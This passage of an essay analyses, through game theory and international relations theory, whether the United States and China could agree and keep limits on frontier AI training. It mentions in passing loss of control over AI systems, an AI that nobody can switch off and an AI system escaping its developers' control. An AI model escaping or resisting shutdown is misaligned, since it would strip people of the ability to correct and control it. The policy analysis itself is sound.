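| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | It races even if certain |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 50% |
| 11 | 3 | −6 | −10 | −11 | 10% |

The top row is the prisoner's dilemma, and the other rows are stag hunts. Abraham and colleagues find the same dividing line between the two games in a model of two identical countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 8 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating alone then gains the country 2 on average, so the game becomes a stag hunt once the shared harm from acceleration is above 2.

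Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is already a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that if these assumptions are true, a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the systems and damage to liberal democracy. War and loss of control would hurt both sides, but damage to liberal democracy would not trouble a party state in the same way.

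But a government that cares more about its lead over a rival than about its own safety still faces a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest this way.

### Treaties that no member wants to leave

The number of states matters as much as the payoffs. Barrett modeled how many countries would join a treaty that no authority could force on them. States first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to make an effort, while each outsider decides for itself.

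In the simplest version, one state's effort gives every state in the world a benefit *b*, and the state that makes the effort gives up *c*. If *c* = 2.5*b*, no state would act alone, because it would give up 2.5*b* to gain *b*. Two members of an agreement would each get 2*b* − 2.5*b*, which is still a loss. With three members, each gains 0.5*b*, and none will leave, because the remaining two would then stop and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth state would get 1.5*b* by joining but 3*b* by staying out, so it doesn't join.

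The stable coalition therefore has three members, whether there are 10 states in the world or 190. If all 190 acted, each would gain 187.5*b*, but with only three members almost all of that gain is lost. In general, the coalition is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, which can be very large if *c* is close to the total benefit. For example, 150 states would all join if *c* were 149*b*, but each would gain only *b*. Barrett concludes that treaties with nearly universal membership are possible mainly where they achieve little.

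He also tested whether the coalition would grow if every state kept every treaty it signed. Keeping agreements is one of the few norms that rival states may share, but in this version of the model it was not enough to enlarge the coalition, because a state that feels bound by its promises can still decline to make any.

The number three also comes up in a common model of climate agreements, for a different reason. Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation* that when the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the size of the cut, at most three countries join, however large the costs and benefits are. He also describes ways to get more members, such as payments, trade sanctions on outsiders, and short agreements that become costly for everybody when a country stays out. Altruism can lead more countries to join, but generous members also make it more attractive to stay outside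 and benefit from their efforts.

The prospects are much better with only two states. Each knows that the agreement ends if it leaves, so neither can expect to leave and still benefit from the other's restraint. Barrett finds that two states can therefore always sustain full cooperation if both gain from acting together. The United States and China are close to this position in frontier AI, because most other countries have no frontier systems to limit and can stay out of an agreement without weakening it.

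That would change if training became much cheaper or companies moved their work to a third country. Barrett also assumes that the states are identical, while the United States has most of the chips. Differences between members don't seem to reduce free riding. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled climate agreements between countries that suffer unequally from pollution, and found that stable coalitions remained very small. Two unequal powers are better off than a large group, since the one that gains more can compensate the other, but they have to bargain over the amount.

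### What the models of AI races find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when the teams know more about each other's progress, which challenges institutionalists' usual expectation that information helps. In this model, a team may consider a disaster no worse than losing to an enemy.

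Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. They model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and they assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, and how far ahead the leader is, the result is one of four situations:

- Preemption: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster.
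- Trust: both would pause if they were sure of each other, as in a stag hunt.
- Harmony: each pauses whatever the other does.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the state behind takes its chance to overtake.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to win, the model predicts a move from preemption to trust when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and from trust to harmony at about 8.9 times. A government that took human extinction seriously would presumably put the ratio above 8.9, so the model implies that it would pause even if its rival did not. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a two-player game with a single choice, and it follows partly from the assumption that a state that pauses may still win, and would win safely.

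The economist David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), he argues that a worse catastrophe does not slow the race at all. His players are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Ruin would strike both, whoever caused it, so a player faces the same loss whether it deploys or waits, and the loss cancels out of the decision. Likewise, in the table above, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, even when the expected harm is 11, because racing yields −10 and holding back yields −11.

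Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mainly about when states choose whether to race. The RAND model describes countries that can still decide whether to start, while Tan's players take the other's racing as given. His result also holds only if the danger stays the same when one side stops. That is doubtful when one side is ahead, because the follower learns from the leader's work, so a pause by the leader would probably slow both. Tan himself thinks sharing the prize could end the race, and states could agree to do that by treaty.

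In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Both then do better by keeping pace with safety research if racing carries a disaster risk above roughly 10% a year. At low risk the firms race, at high risk they keep to the safe pace, and in between they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder when firms see their rivals' new capabilities only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

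An agreement that works at first may stop working later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two rivals that pause development but keep adding computing power, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret effort would succeed. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start, but less than six after two years. In Gan's example, monitoring for cheating starts to cost more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months.

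Both periods are much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes for the United States and China in Plan A. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the exact lengths mean little. But computing power would probably keep growing during a pause, and the two governments would then have to renew or tighten the terms regularly.

In the recent models, selfish states do not always race. But the models give no reason to think that a common danger is enough to prevent a race, since in most of them each side holds back only if it believes the other will too.

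### Whether governments see the same danger

The weakest premise in the institutionalist case is that governments recognise the common risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries view the risks and rewards the same way, and list this as a limitation. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fixed fact, but concede that governments act on what they perceive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI posed risks to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from the United States and its allies. Governments can also change their minds. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump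 revoked in January 2025.

More recent evidence suggests that Washington and Beijing share only some of the risks. After the two presidents met in May 2026, Bessent spoke of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose starting talks with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They want experts to develop a common understanding of these risks before anyone negotiates limits, which implies that it does not exist yet. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

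A government can reduce much of the risk of misuse by guarding its own models, without slowing its research. Concern about misuse is therefore a better reason to exchange testing methods than to limit training. The two sides may also fear different things about the same system. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It shared the model with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their defences. Americans could see a dangerous tool that needed guarding, while Beijing had reason to worry that its rival had the tool and China did not.

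When two governments disagree about how harmful racing would be, the one that worries less can decide the outcome for both. Suppose, using the payoffs above, that the liberal state expects a harm of 11 from racing and the party state expects only 1. The party state can get 4 by racing alone and 3 by holding back, so it races. The liberal state, if it understands this, races as well.

The two governments can have different fears, however. A party state might hold back because it fears an AI that it cannot censor, and a liberal state because it fears an AI that nobody can switch off. A training limit could address both fears. Each government needs a strong enough reason of its own and good evidence that the other has one too.

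Values can still affect the calculation, because they influence how bad each state thinks the other's victory would be. A government that finds its rival's political system unpleasant might set *S*, the payoff for holding back alone, at 0. One that expects the rival to destroy its way of life might set it at −10. With an expected harm of 3, the first government will hold back if it is 50% sure that the other will do the same, but the second has to be about 92% sure.

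## The case that power politics defeats such agreements

Realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power between them. They think a government has reason to fear a stronger rival even when it has nothing against the rival's values. So they would expect the United States and China to struggle over limits on AI even if both were democracies.

John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, bases this view on five assumptions:

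- No authority stands above states to protect them.
- Every state has some military means of hurting others.
- No state can be certain what another intends, and intentions can change quickly.
- States want above all to survive.
- They think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate because their information is poor.

None of these assumptions makes states aggressive by itself, and none concerns values. Mearsheimer argues that together they lead states to fear each other and to seek as much power over their rivals as they can get. He points out that Britain and France began to worry about a united Germany at the end of the Cold War, although the three had been close allies for almost 45 years. Democracies can evidently be wary of each other's power, but this wariness did not keep France and Germany from adopting a common currency within a decade.

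In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that the theory's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support its conclusions. Slenzok mainly objects that the theory treats national survival as an absolute goal. A government that weighs survival against other goals may accept some risk from a rival in return for other benefits.

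### When the other side gains more

Institutionalists see cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Realists add that an agreement can be dangerous for a state even if nobody cheats, because a rival may gain more from it, a concern they call relative gains. Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) and argued that institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy discourages states from cooperating.

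In the earlier payoffs for the training limit, racing alone yielded 5, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Suppose each government also counts its lead over its rival as a gain and any shortfall as a loss. Racing alone is now worth 10, because the state gets 5 and finishes 5 ahead. The payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing stay the same, so the discount factor needed to keep the limit rises from 0.5 to about 0.78.

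A common danger also restrains such governments less. A catastrophe that hurts both countries equally leaves neither ahead, so it does not reduce the relative gain from racing alone. In the earlier calculation, a state stopped wanting to cheat on a cautious partner once the expected harm exceeded 2. For these governments, the expected harm must exceed 7. A government that cared only about beating its rival would race however great the shared harm.

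Realists disagree about how much states care about gaining power. Mearsheimer notes that some other realists think states mainly want to preserve the existing balance of power. Such a state could accept a limit on AI training that left the balance unchanged.

Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect the distribution of power and address worries about cheating, and he counts the arms control agreements of the Cold War among them. But he argues that institutions have little effect of their own, and that powerful states design them to keep or increase their share of power. In his view, the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and NATO was an American tool for managing that balance.

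Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that governments would be unlikely to invest so much in institutions that made so little difference. They also point out that Mearsheimer had forecast NATO's decline after the Soviet collapse, and that it did not happen. He could answer that the alliance survived because it still served American power, but that makes his theory difficult to test.

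AI diplomacy so far is consistent with Mearsheimer's view. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power between them. But institutionalists would also expect rivals to start with something easy, so the agreement does little to show which theory is right.

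### Why a rising state cannot reassure a declining one

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that because war harms both sides, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may miss it because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. They may also face a commitment problem, in which both want a settlement but one can't guarantee that it will keep to it later. Fearon's argument does not require states to be hungry for power or unsure of each other's motives, and the commitment problem remains even if they know everything about each other.

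In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide something worth 1 a year. Each year the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on. Let *p*₁ be the declining state's chance of winning this year, *p*₂ its lower chance in every later year, *c* its one-off cost of fighting and *δ* its discount factor. (Fearon uses the rising state's chances, which gives the same result.) Fighting now is worth

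*p*₁/(1 − *δ*) − *c*.

If the declining state waits, the rising state will offer it just enough from next year on to make fighting pointless, which is *p*₂ − (1 − *δ*)*c* a year. The rising state can try to make up for this in advance, but it can't give away more than the whole prize this year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *δ*[*p*₂ − (1 − *δ*)*c*]/(1 − *δ*).

The declining state breaks out if fighting is worth more than this, a condition that simplifies to

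*p*₁ − *δp*₂ > (1 − *δ*)[1 + (1 − *δ*)*c*].

Here are some results for a state that now has a 0.7 chance of winning and would pay a cost of 1:

| Later chance of winning | Discount factor | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.9 | 6 | 6.22 | Wait |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 6 | 2.80 | Fight |
| 0.68 | 0.99 | 69 | 67.33 | Fight |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the state tolerates a fall to about 0.66 but no further. With a discount factor of 0.99, it fights over a fall of only 0.02. Patience helped states cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes them more willing to fight, because a patient state cares more about the bad years ahead. The political scientist Dustin Tingley also concludes that when one side's bargaining strength is going to grow, a greater likelihood of continued interaction makes war more likely.

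The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If we apply the same test year by year, the declining state would accept a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten equal steps, because the rising state could compensate it for each one. It would fight over a sudden fall because the rising state could not compensate it enough in any single year.

Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

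The problem is worse when states bargain over the sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Similarly, a state that gives up computing chips has less to bargain with next time.

Fearon's model is about war, but a state could also break out of an AI agreement by leaving it and racing, which would do it less harm than war. Either China or the United States could be the declining state. China would be if American AI began to speed up American research and the American lead grew. The United States would be if a pause made it easier for China to catch up, as in Gan's example. Relative strength could also change quickly once a state cheats. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that took only around four months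 to build.

The temptation to leave may be weaker than the model implies, because the model assumes that a fight settles the matter for good. Leaving an agreement is worth less if the other side can respond by racing too. Fearon also mentions that the rising state could remedy the problem by giving up some of what is making it stronger. European powers used to do something similar when one of them acquired territory and let its neighbours make compensating gains. The leader in AI could sell chips to the follower or leave some of its own unused, though its government would have to defend this at home.

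### Holding out for better terms

Even states that could keep an agreement must first settle its terms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models this as a contest in which each state wants a different version of the deal and waits for the other to give in. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A long time horizon makes the deal easier to keep, as institutionalists say, but it also makes both states bargain harder, because the winner will enjoy better terms for longer.

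If neither side concedes at once, the average delay is

*g*/(*r*[1 + *n*₁ + *n*₂ − *g*]).

Here *g* is how much more a state gains each year from its preferred version than from the other, and *r* is the annual discount rate, which is low for patient states. *n*₁ and *n*₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. Suppose a training limit is worth 1 a year in total, the two versions split this 60–40 and 40–60, and having no limit harms each state by 0.1 a year. The average delay is then two years if the discount rate is 10%, but ten years if it is 2%. Greater danger shortens the delay. If having no limit harmed each state by 1 a year, the delay at 2% would fall to about 3.6 years.

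The state that loses less without an agreement has more bargaining power. It may refuse to comply with any version that favours the other side, so the only workable deal may be the one on its terms.

Fearon thinks this explains much of the early nuclear arms race better than fear of cheating does. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought America's greater potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who wanted to keep the lead in chips could reason the same way. The evidence for Fearon's account is only suggestive, because a government's patience is hard to measure. He also accepts that poor monitoring helped discourage serious talks in the 1950s.

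His model implies that states won't negotiate seriously if they think nobody could enforce the result. The plans for the US–China dialogue don't include training limits, which could mean that both governments think such limits would be unenforceable, or that at least one of them expects better terms later.

### If a lead could end the game

The institutionalist argument holds only if a cheated state can retaliate. In his 1995 article, Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, however patient they are, because a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate in the next round. Mearsheimer likewise warns that cheating on a military agreement can shift the balance of power fast enough to cause a decisive defeat.

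Fearon shows that a settlement can hold only if the advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined harm that conflict would do to both sides. Suppose a state has a 0.3 chance of winning if it strikes second and 0.6 if it strikes first, and conflict does each side harm worth 0.2 of the prize. The advantage is 0.3 and the combined harm is 0.4, so some settlement can hold. If striking first raised the chance to 0.9, the advantage would be 0.6 and no settlement could hold. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in this case and in the case of a declining state.

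Some people expect advanced AI to create this situation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk that states will fight a pre-emptive war before one of them develops it. The advocates of racing whom Katzke and Futerman answered also expect advanced AI to give a decisive advantage, and they want the United States to get it first.

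Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had already lived in peace with the same weapons and did not think that one side would have to attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed.

Even when other states cannot retaliate, a state might keep an agreement to protect its reputation. Finke expects the great powers would keep an agreement to limit AI mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. But a good reputation is most useful to a state that still gains from trading with others, and Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI would gain much from trade with states that lack it.

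### How far ahead the United States is

A lead is decisive only if the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage before the follower catches up. Finke, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Few countries could overpower a nuclear-armed rival in seven months with existing weapons. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and that four-year lead did not end its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

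The small size of the gap also suggests that followers can keep up. China has stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power. It can presumably learn from what American companies release, which makes a runaway lead less likely.

The number of months between two countries' best AI models does not measure the gap in their military power. American companies may also have better systems that they have not released. The lead has been short so far, but it could become much longer if AI systems take over most AI research, because the first country to reach that point would then improve its systems faster. Even a seven-month lead might be decisive if a new system could find and disable the other side's nuclear forces. A sceptic has to expect some such change, since the present gap is not decisive.

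### A contest to be won

The American and Chinese governments both speak of AI as a contest. War on the Rocks quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Washington's actions are consistent with this language. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente after the November summit.

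Statements like these are weak evidence of how much each government would risk. Politicians also talk about winning in trade and sport, where the loser is expected to survive, and China's plan to reach the commanding heights of technology does not require it to hold them alone. Chip controls are better evidence because they cost American companies sales. They suggest that Washington cares about relative gains, though perhaps only in technology with military uses.

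The same governments also fear some outcomes that would benefit neither, such as a war that began by mistake or an AI system that escaped its developers' control. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report produced by AI nearly started a war between them in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Even a government that wants to win therefore has a reason to cooperate on preventing accidents. It has less reason to slow down, especially if it thinks it can build the system safely and its rival can't.

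Past arms control between rivals also counts less against the sceptic than it seems to, because Mearsheimer's theory allows for it. War on the Rocks considers AI a harder case because its military value is so uncertain, and it is changing so fast, that great powers will be reluctant to accept any constraint on developing it. But that uncertainty could also make them more willing to accept constraints, since a government that can't tell who would win has more reason to insure itself against losing.

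The sceptic is right about training limits only if one of two conditions holds. The first is that one state could turn a lead of several months into lasting control before the other could catch up or retaliate, and wants that control more than it fears the harm both might suffer. The second applies if a lead is less decisive, and is that relative strength would shift under the agreement too suddenly for the state that gains to compensate the one that loses. Neither condition would prevent the two governments from running an incident channel, since a warning about a malfunction gives neither of them much of a lead.

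## The case that lasting agreements need shared values

People who think lasting agreements need shared values agree with realists that a deal based only on interests will probably fail once one side becomes much stronger. But they think an agreement can survive such a change if the parties also believe it is right.

### Keeping a deal for moral reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls gave this argument its best-known form. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how citizens with different religions and philosophies can live under one constitution. He contrasted lasting agreement with a modus vivendi, which he compared to a treaty that two rival states keep only while it serves their interests. Rawls thought that toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was a modus vivendi. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy,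 so neither had a reason to tolerate the other once it was strong enough not to.

Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for moral reasons of their own. A Catholic might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state shouldn't punish opinions. Rawls thought such a consensus was possible even if citizens could never agree on his whole theory of justice (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). The parties have different reasons, as in a compromise, but these reasons don't depend on who is stronger, so a group that becomes dominant will go on respecting the others.

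The earlier example of the training limit shows roughly how much moral reasons would have to count. A government with an effective discount factor of 0.855 broke the limit when racing alone yielded 20, because keeping the limit was worth about 20.7 to it in total and breaking it about 25.9. The government would keep the limit if it regarded breaking its word as a loss of more than 5.2, which is more than it gains from a year and a half of mutual restraint. The calculation is the same whether the government believes in human rights or only that promises bind, which is part of the thin common ground. Ideals can also be a reason to leave an agreement, for example if voters in the liberal state come to see a deal with the party state as complicity in repression.

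In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extended his theory to international relations without requiring every country to be liberal. He thought liberal peoples could have stable relations with "decent" peoples, whose governments are not democratic but have no aggressive aims, respect basic human rights and consult the groups that make up their society. Both would accept eight principles, which include keeping treaties, staying out of each other's affairs and going to war only in self-defence. They would also honour a short list of human rights, which includes life, freedom from slavery, property and some liberty of conscience, but not a right to vote.

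Most of these principles demand little, so Rawls asks much less of states than of citizens. But the human rights and the duty to consult require more than survival and reciprocity. Whether a party state meets these two requirements depends on how it treats dissenters and minorities, and the liberal state and the party state would probably disagree about that. If the party state does not meet them, the liberal state can have only a modus vivendi with it under Rawls's theory.

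Rawls's evidence is also weakest on relations between democracies and other states, which matter most for AI. He relies heavily on the record of peace among democracies, which is little evidence of how they deal with other states, and his main example of a "decent" non-liberal people is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. In *Political Liberalism* he describes how people who first accept liberal rules grudgingly can come to value them because they work. If states can learn in the same way, they don't need shared values when they sign an agreement.

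### What a society of states has in common

Hedley Bull belonged to the English School, a group of scholars who think that states can form a society even without a government above them. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he distinguishes such a society from a system of states, whose members only take account of each other's moves. Members of a society think that common rules bind them, and they run common institutions, which for Bull include diplomacy, international law, the balance of power and the special role of the great powers. Governments with opposite ideals can still want the three things he thought every society needs: some limits on violence, some assurance that people will keep their promises and some stability of possession.

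Members of the school disagree about what else states can agree on. Pluralists think the common rules rarely go beyond coexistence, while solidarists think states can also agree on standards of justice, such as human rights, and enforce them together. A limit on AI training meant to prevent a catastrophe is compatible with pluralism because it concerns survival. The ban on forged citizens would need a more solidarist society of states, at least if it is meant to protect people from their own government.

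Bull himself worried that even minimal rules might not survive in a worldwide society of states, because earlier societies of states, such as the Greek cities and Christian Europe, had a common culture. The evidence since then is fairly encouraging. Former colonies in Asia and Africa adopted embassies, treaties and sovereignty, and many now defend sovereignty more firmly than European states do. Iran's seizure of American diplomats, which Krasner discusses, is the best-known exception, but Iran still sends ambassadors abroad and expects other governments to protect them.

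### Norms that change what states want

Constructivists object that these arguments treat a state's interests as given. They think norms can change what a government wants, so values may matter even where each side seems to follow its interests.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. She compares American decisions in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945, leaders hardly debated whether the atomic bomb was acceptable. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw public revulsion as an obstacle and tried to weaken it. By 1991, most officials found using nuclear weapons almost unthinkable. She argues that leaders at first weighed the norm as a constraint, and that it later became part of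 their idea of how a civilised country behaves.

Other scholars give more weight to prudence. T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use", and argues that leaders uphold this tradition partly because they fear setting a precedent. In survey experiments that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most American respondents approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians that would save American soldiers. This suggests that the taboo is weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account implies, though approving a strike in a survey is much easier than ordering one.

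Even if Tannenwald is right, her history doesn't show that rivals need to share a broad set of values. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite political ideals, and Moscow supported early campaigns against the bomb partly because it had fewer nuclear weapons. The two came to share a conviction about one kind of weapon. That conviction took decades to develop, and it began after people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A comparable norm against some use of AI might also develop only after a disaster.

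In *Let's Argue!* (2000), the political scientist Thomas Risse draws on Habermas and says that negotiators need a common lifeworld before they can persuade each other. A lifeworld is the background of experiences and assumptions that people take for granted when they talk. Negotiators also have to treat each other as equals and be able to see a question from the other side. Risse thinks international institutions can supply much of this background.

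His main case is German unification in 1990. President George H. W. Bush argued that the Helsinki Final Act, which both superpowers had signed in 1975, let every country choose its own alliances. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that this applied to a united Germany, which could then stay in NATO. The two governments still had very different political systems, but they shared a text to argue from. West Germany was also offering Moscow large loans while the Soviet economy was failing, so it is hard to say how much the argument achieved by itself.

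Müller, in *Grenzen der Logiken und Logik der Grenzen*, goes further and argues that even bargaining has a moral background, because negotiators expect fairness and reciprocity. He cites experiments, brain research and primate studies as evidence that this expectation is part of human nature. If so, nearly all governments share it. But Müller adds that people disagree widely about what is fair in a given case, and that they resent unfairness most when they or their own group suffer it. A shared sense of fairness could therefore make disputes more bitter, for example over what kind of limit on AI training is fair.

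Müller doubts that persuasion can resolve the conflicts over values that arise as Western dominance declines, and he expects states to compromise instead. On human rights, they have often added one side's list to the other's, so conventions on individual rights now exist alongside declarations on group rights, such as the right to development. No government had to give up its own ranking of these rights, but individual rights came first in practice while the West was dominant. A text on AI could likewise mention both personal freedom and social stability, and the stronger side would then have more influence over which came first.

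The requirements are lower still for Neyer, in *Discourse and Order*. He thinks states can deliberate without common ethical concerns, or even a common understanding of the problem, if they meet three conditions:

- They agree on basic norms, such as those in a treaty.
- They don't use threats or promises to get their way.
- They accept that a third party may judge their arguments.

This removes the need for thick values, but Washington and Beijing would have to stop using chips and rare earths as leverage and let a third party settle their disputes. They might find that harder than agreeing on some values. Neyer's main evidence comes from the European Union, which has a court to settle disputes between its members, and he acknowledges that those members share ethical concerns.

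### A treaty for states with the same values

Some governments have already tried to base AI rules on common values. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drafted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law and opened it for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The text names the three values in its title as its basis. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that "share the same values", whereas the United Nations convention on treaties is open to nations whatever their social systems. The preamble also opposes the use of AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship.

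The convention binds states that ratify it. They must protect privacy, equality and human dignity, assess the risks of AI systems, and give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights. They must also protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

Shared values do help in the case of the forged citizens. The convention applies mainly to public authorities, so a government whose propaganda office faked its supporters could not claim that the rules applied only to others. It might invoke national security, but the text requires even security activities to respect the country's democratic institutions. States that agree on the purpose of such a ban need only a few lines to settle the case that divided the liberal state and the party state.

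The convention does much less about the agreements that matter most between rivals:

- National defence is outside its scope.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each party may choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures".

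Most of the training of frontier models would therefore fall outside the convention. Some of the governments that negotiated it have powerful armies or leading AI companies, and despite their shared values they did not accept limits on either. They don't even treat companies the same way. Norway and the European Union have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to private actors, the EU mainly through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

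The treaty is weakly enforced. Each party has to set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties within two years. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* notes that the text contains no specific sanctions for governments that don't comply. A party can leave with about three months' notice.

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states,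 so it still needed four more. Of the eleven non-members that the Council of Europe lists as having taken part in the drafting, six had not signed, including Australia and Mexico.

These numbers show that common values don't make governments ratify quickly, but not that the convention has failed, since ratification often takes years. Governments can also change after signing. The United States signed in September 2024, four months before President Trump took office.

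China cannot currently join the convention. Only Council of Europe members, states that helped draft the text and the European Union may sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other states, but every existing party has to agree. A treaty of this kind can deepen cooperation among like-minded states, but it leaves out China, one of the two states that any agreement on frontier AI needs.

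### Agreements without a common theory

Some philosophers defend the modus vivendi that Rawls thought inadequate. John Gray argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that people can live well in many incompatible ways, so politics should seek terms on which these ways of life can coexist. John Horton argues in a 2010 article that the parties to a modus vivendi have to find it acceptable, even if reluctantly, so it is more than a pause in which each side waits for an advantage. They may accept it out of a mixture of fear, habit and decency. It can break down, but so can a moral consensus, because people change their beliefs.

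The religious conflicts that Rawls had in mind offer these philosophers some support. The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and it prevented a general religious war in Germany for 63 years. It did not cover Calvinists, who grew more numerous. The Peace of Westphalia (1648) included them, fixed most church property as it had stood in 1624, and stopped the religious majority in the imperial assembly from outvoting the minority on matters of faith. This settlement lasted, with many disputes, until the empire ended in 1806. Neither side had to accept that the other's religion was as good as its own. But the princes were all Christians and shared courts and an emperor, so they had more in common than the United States and China do.

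Gray thinks a regime that practises genocide or institutionalises torture is illegitimate, so he does not accept every settlement. This minimum is fairly close to Rawls's short list of human rights and to the moral core of Habermas's model. The two camps therefore disagree less about what states must share than the contrast between a truce and a consensus suggests.

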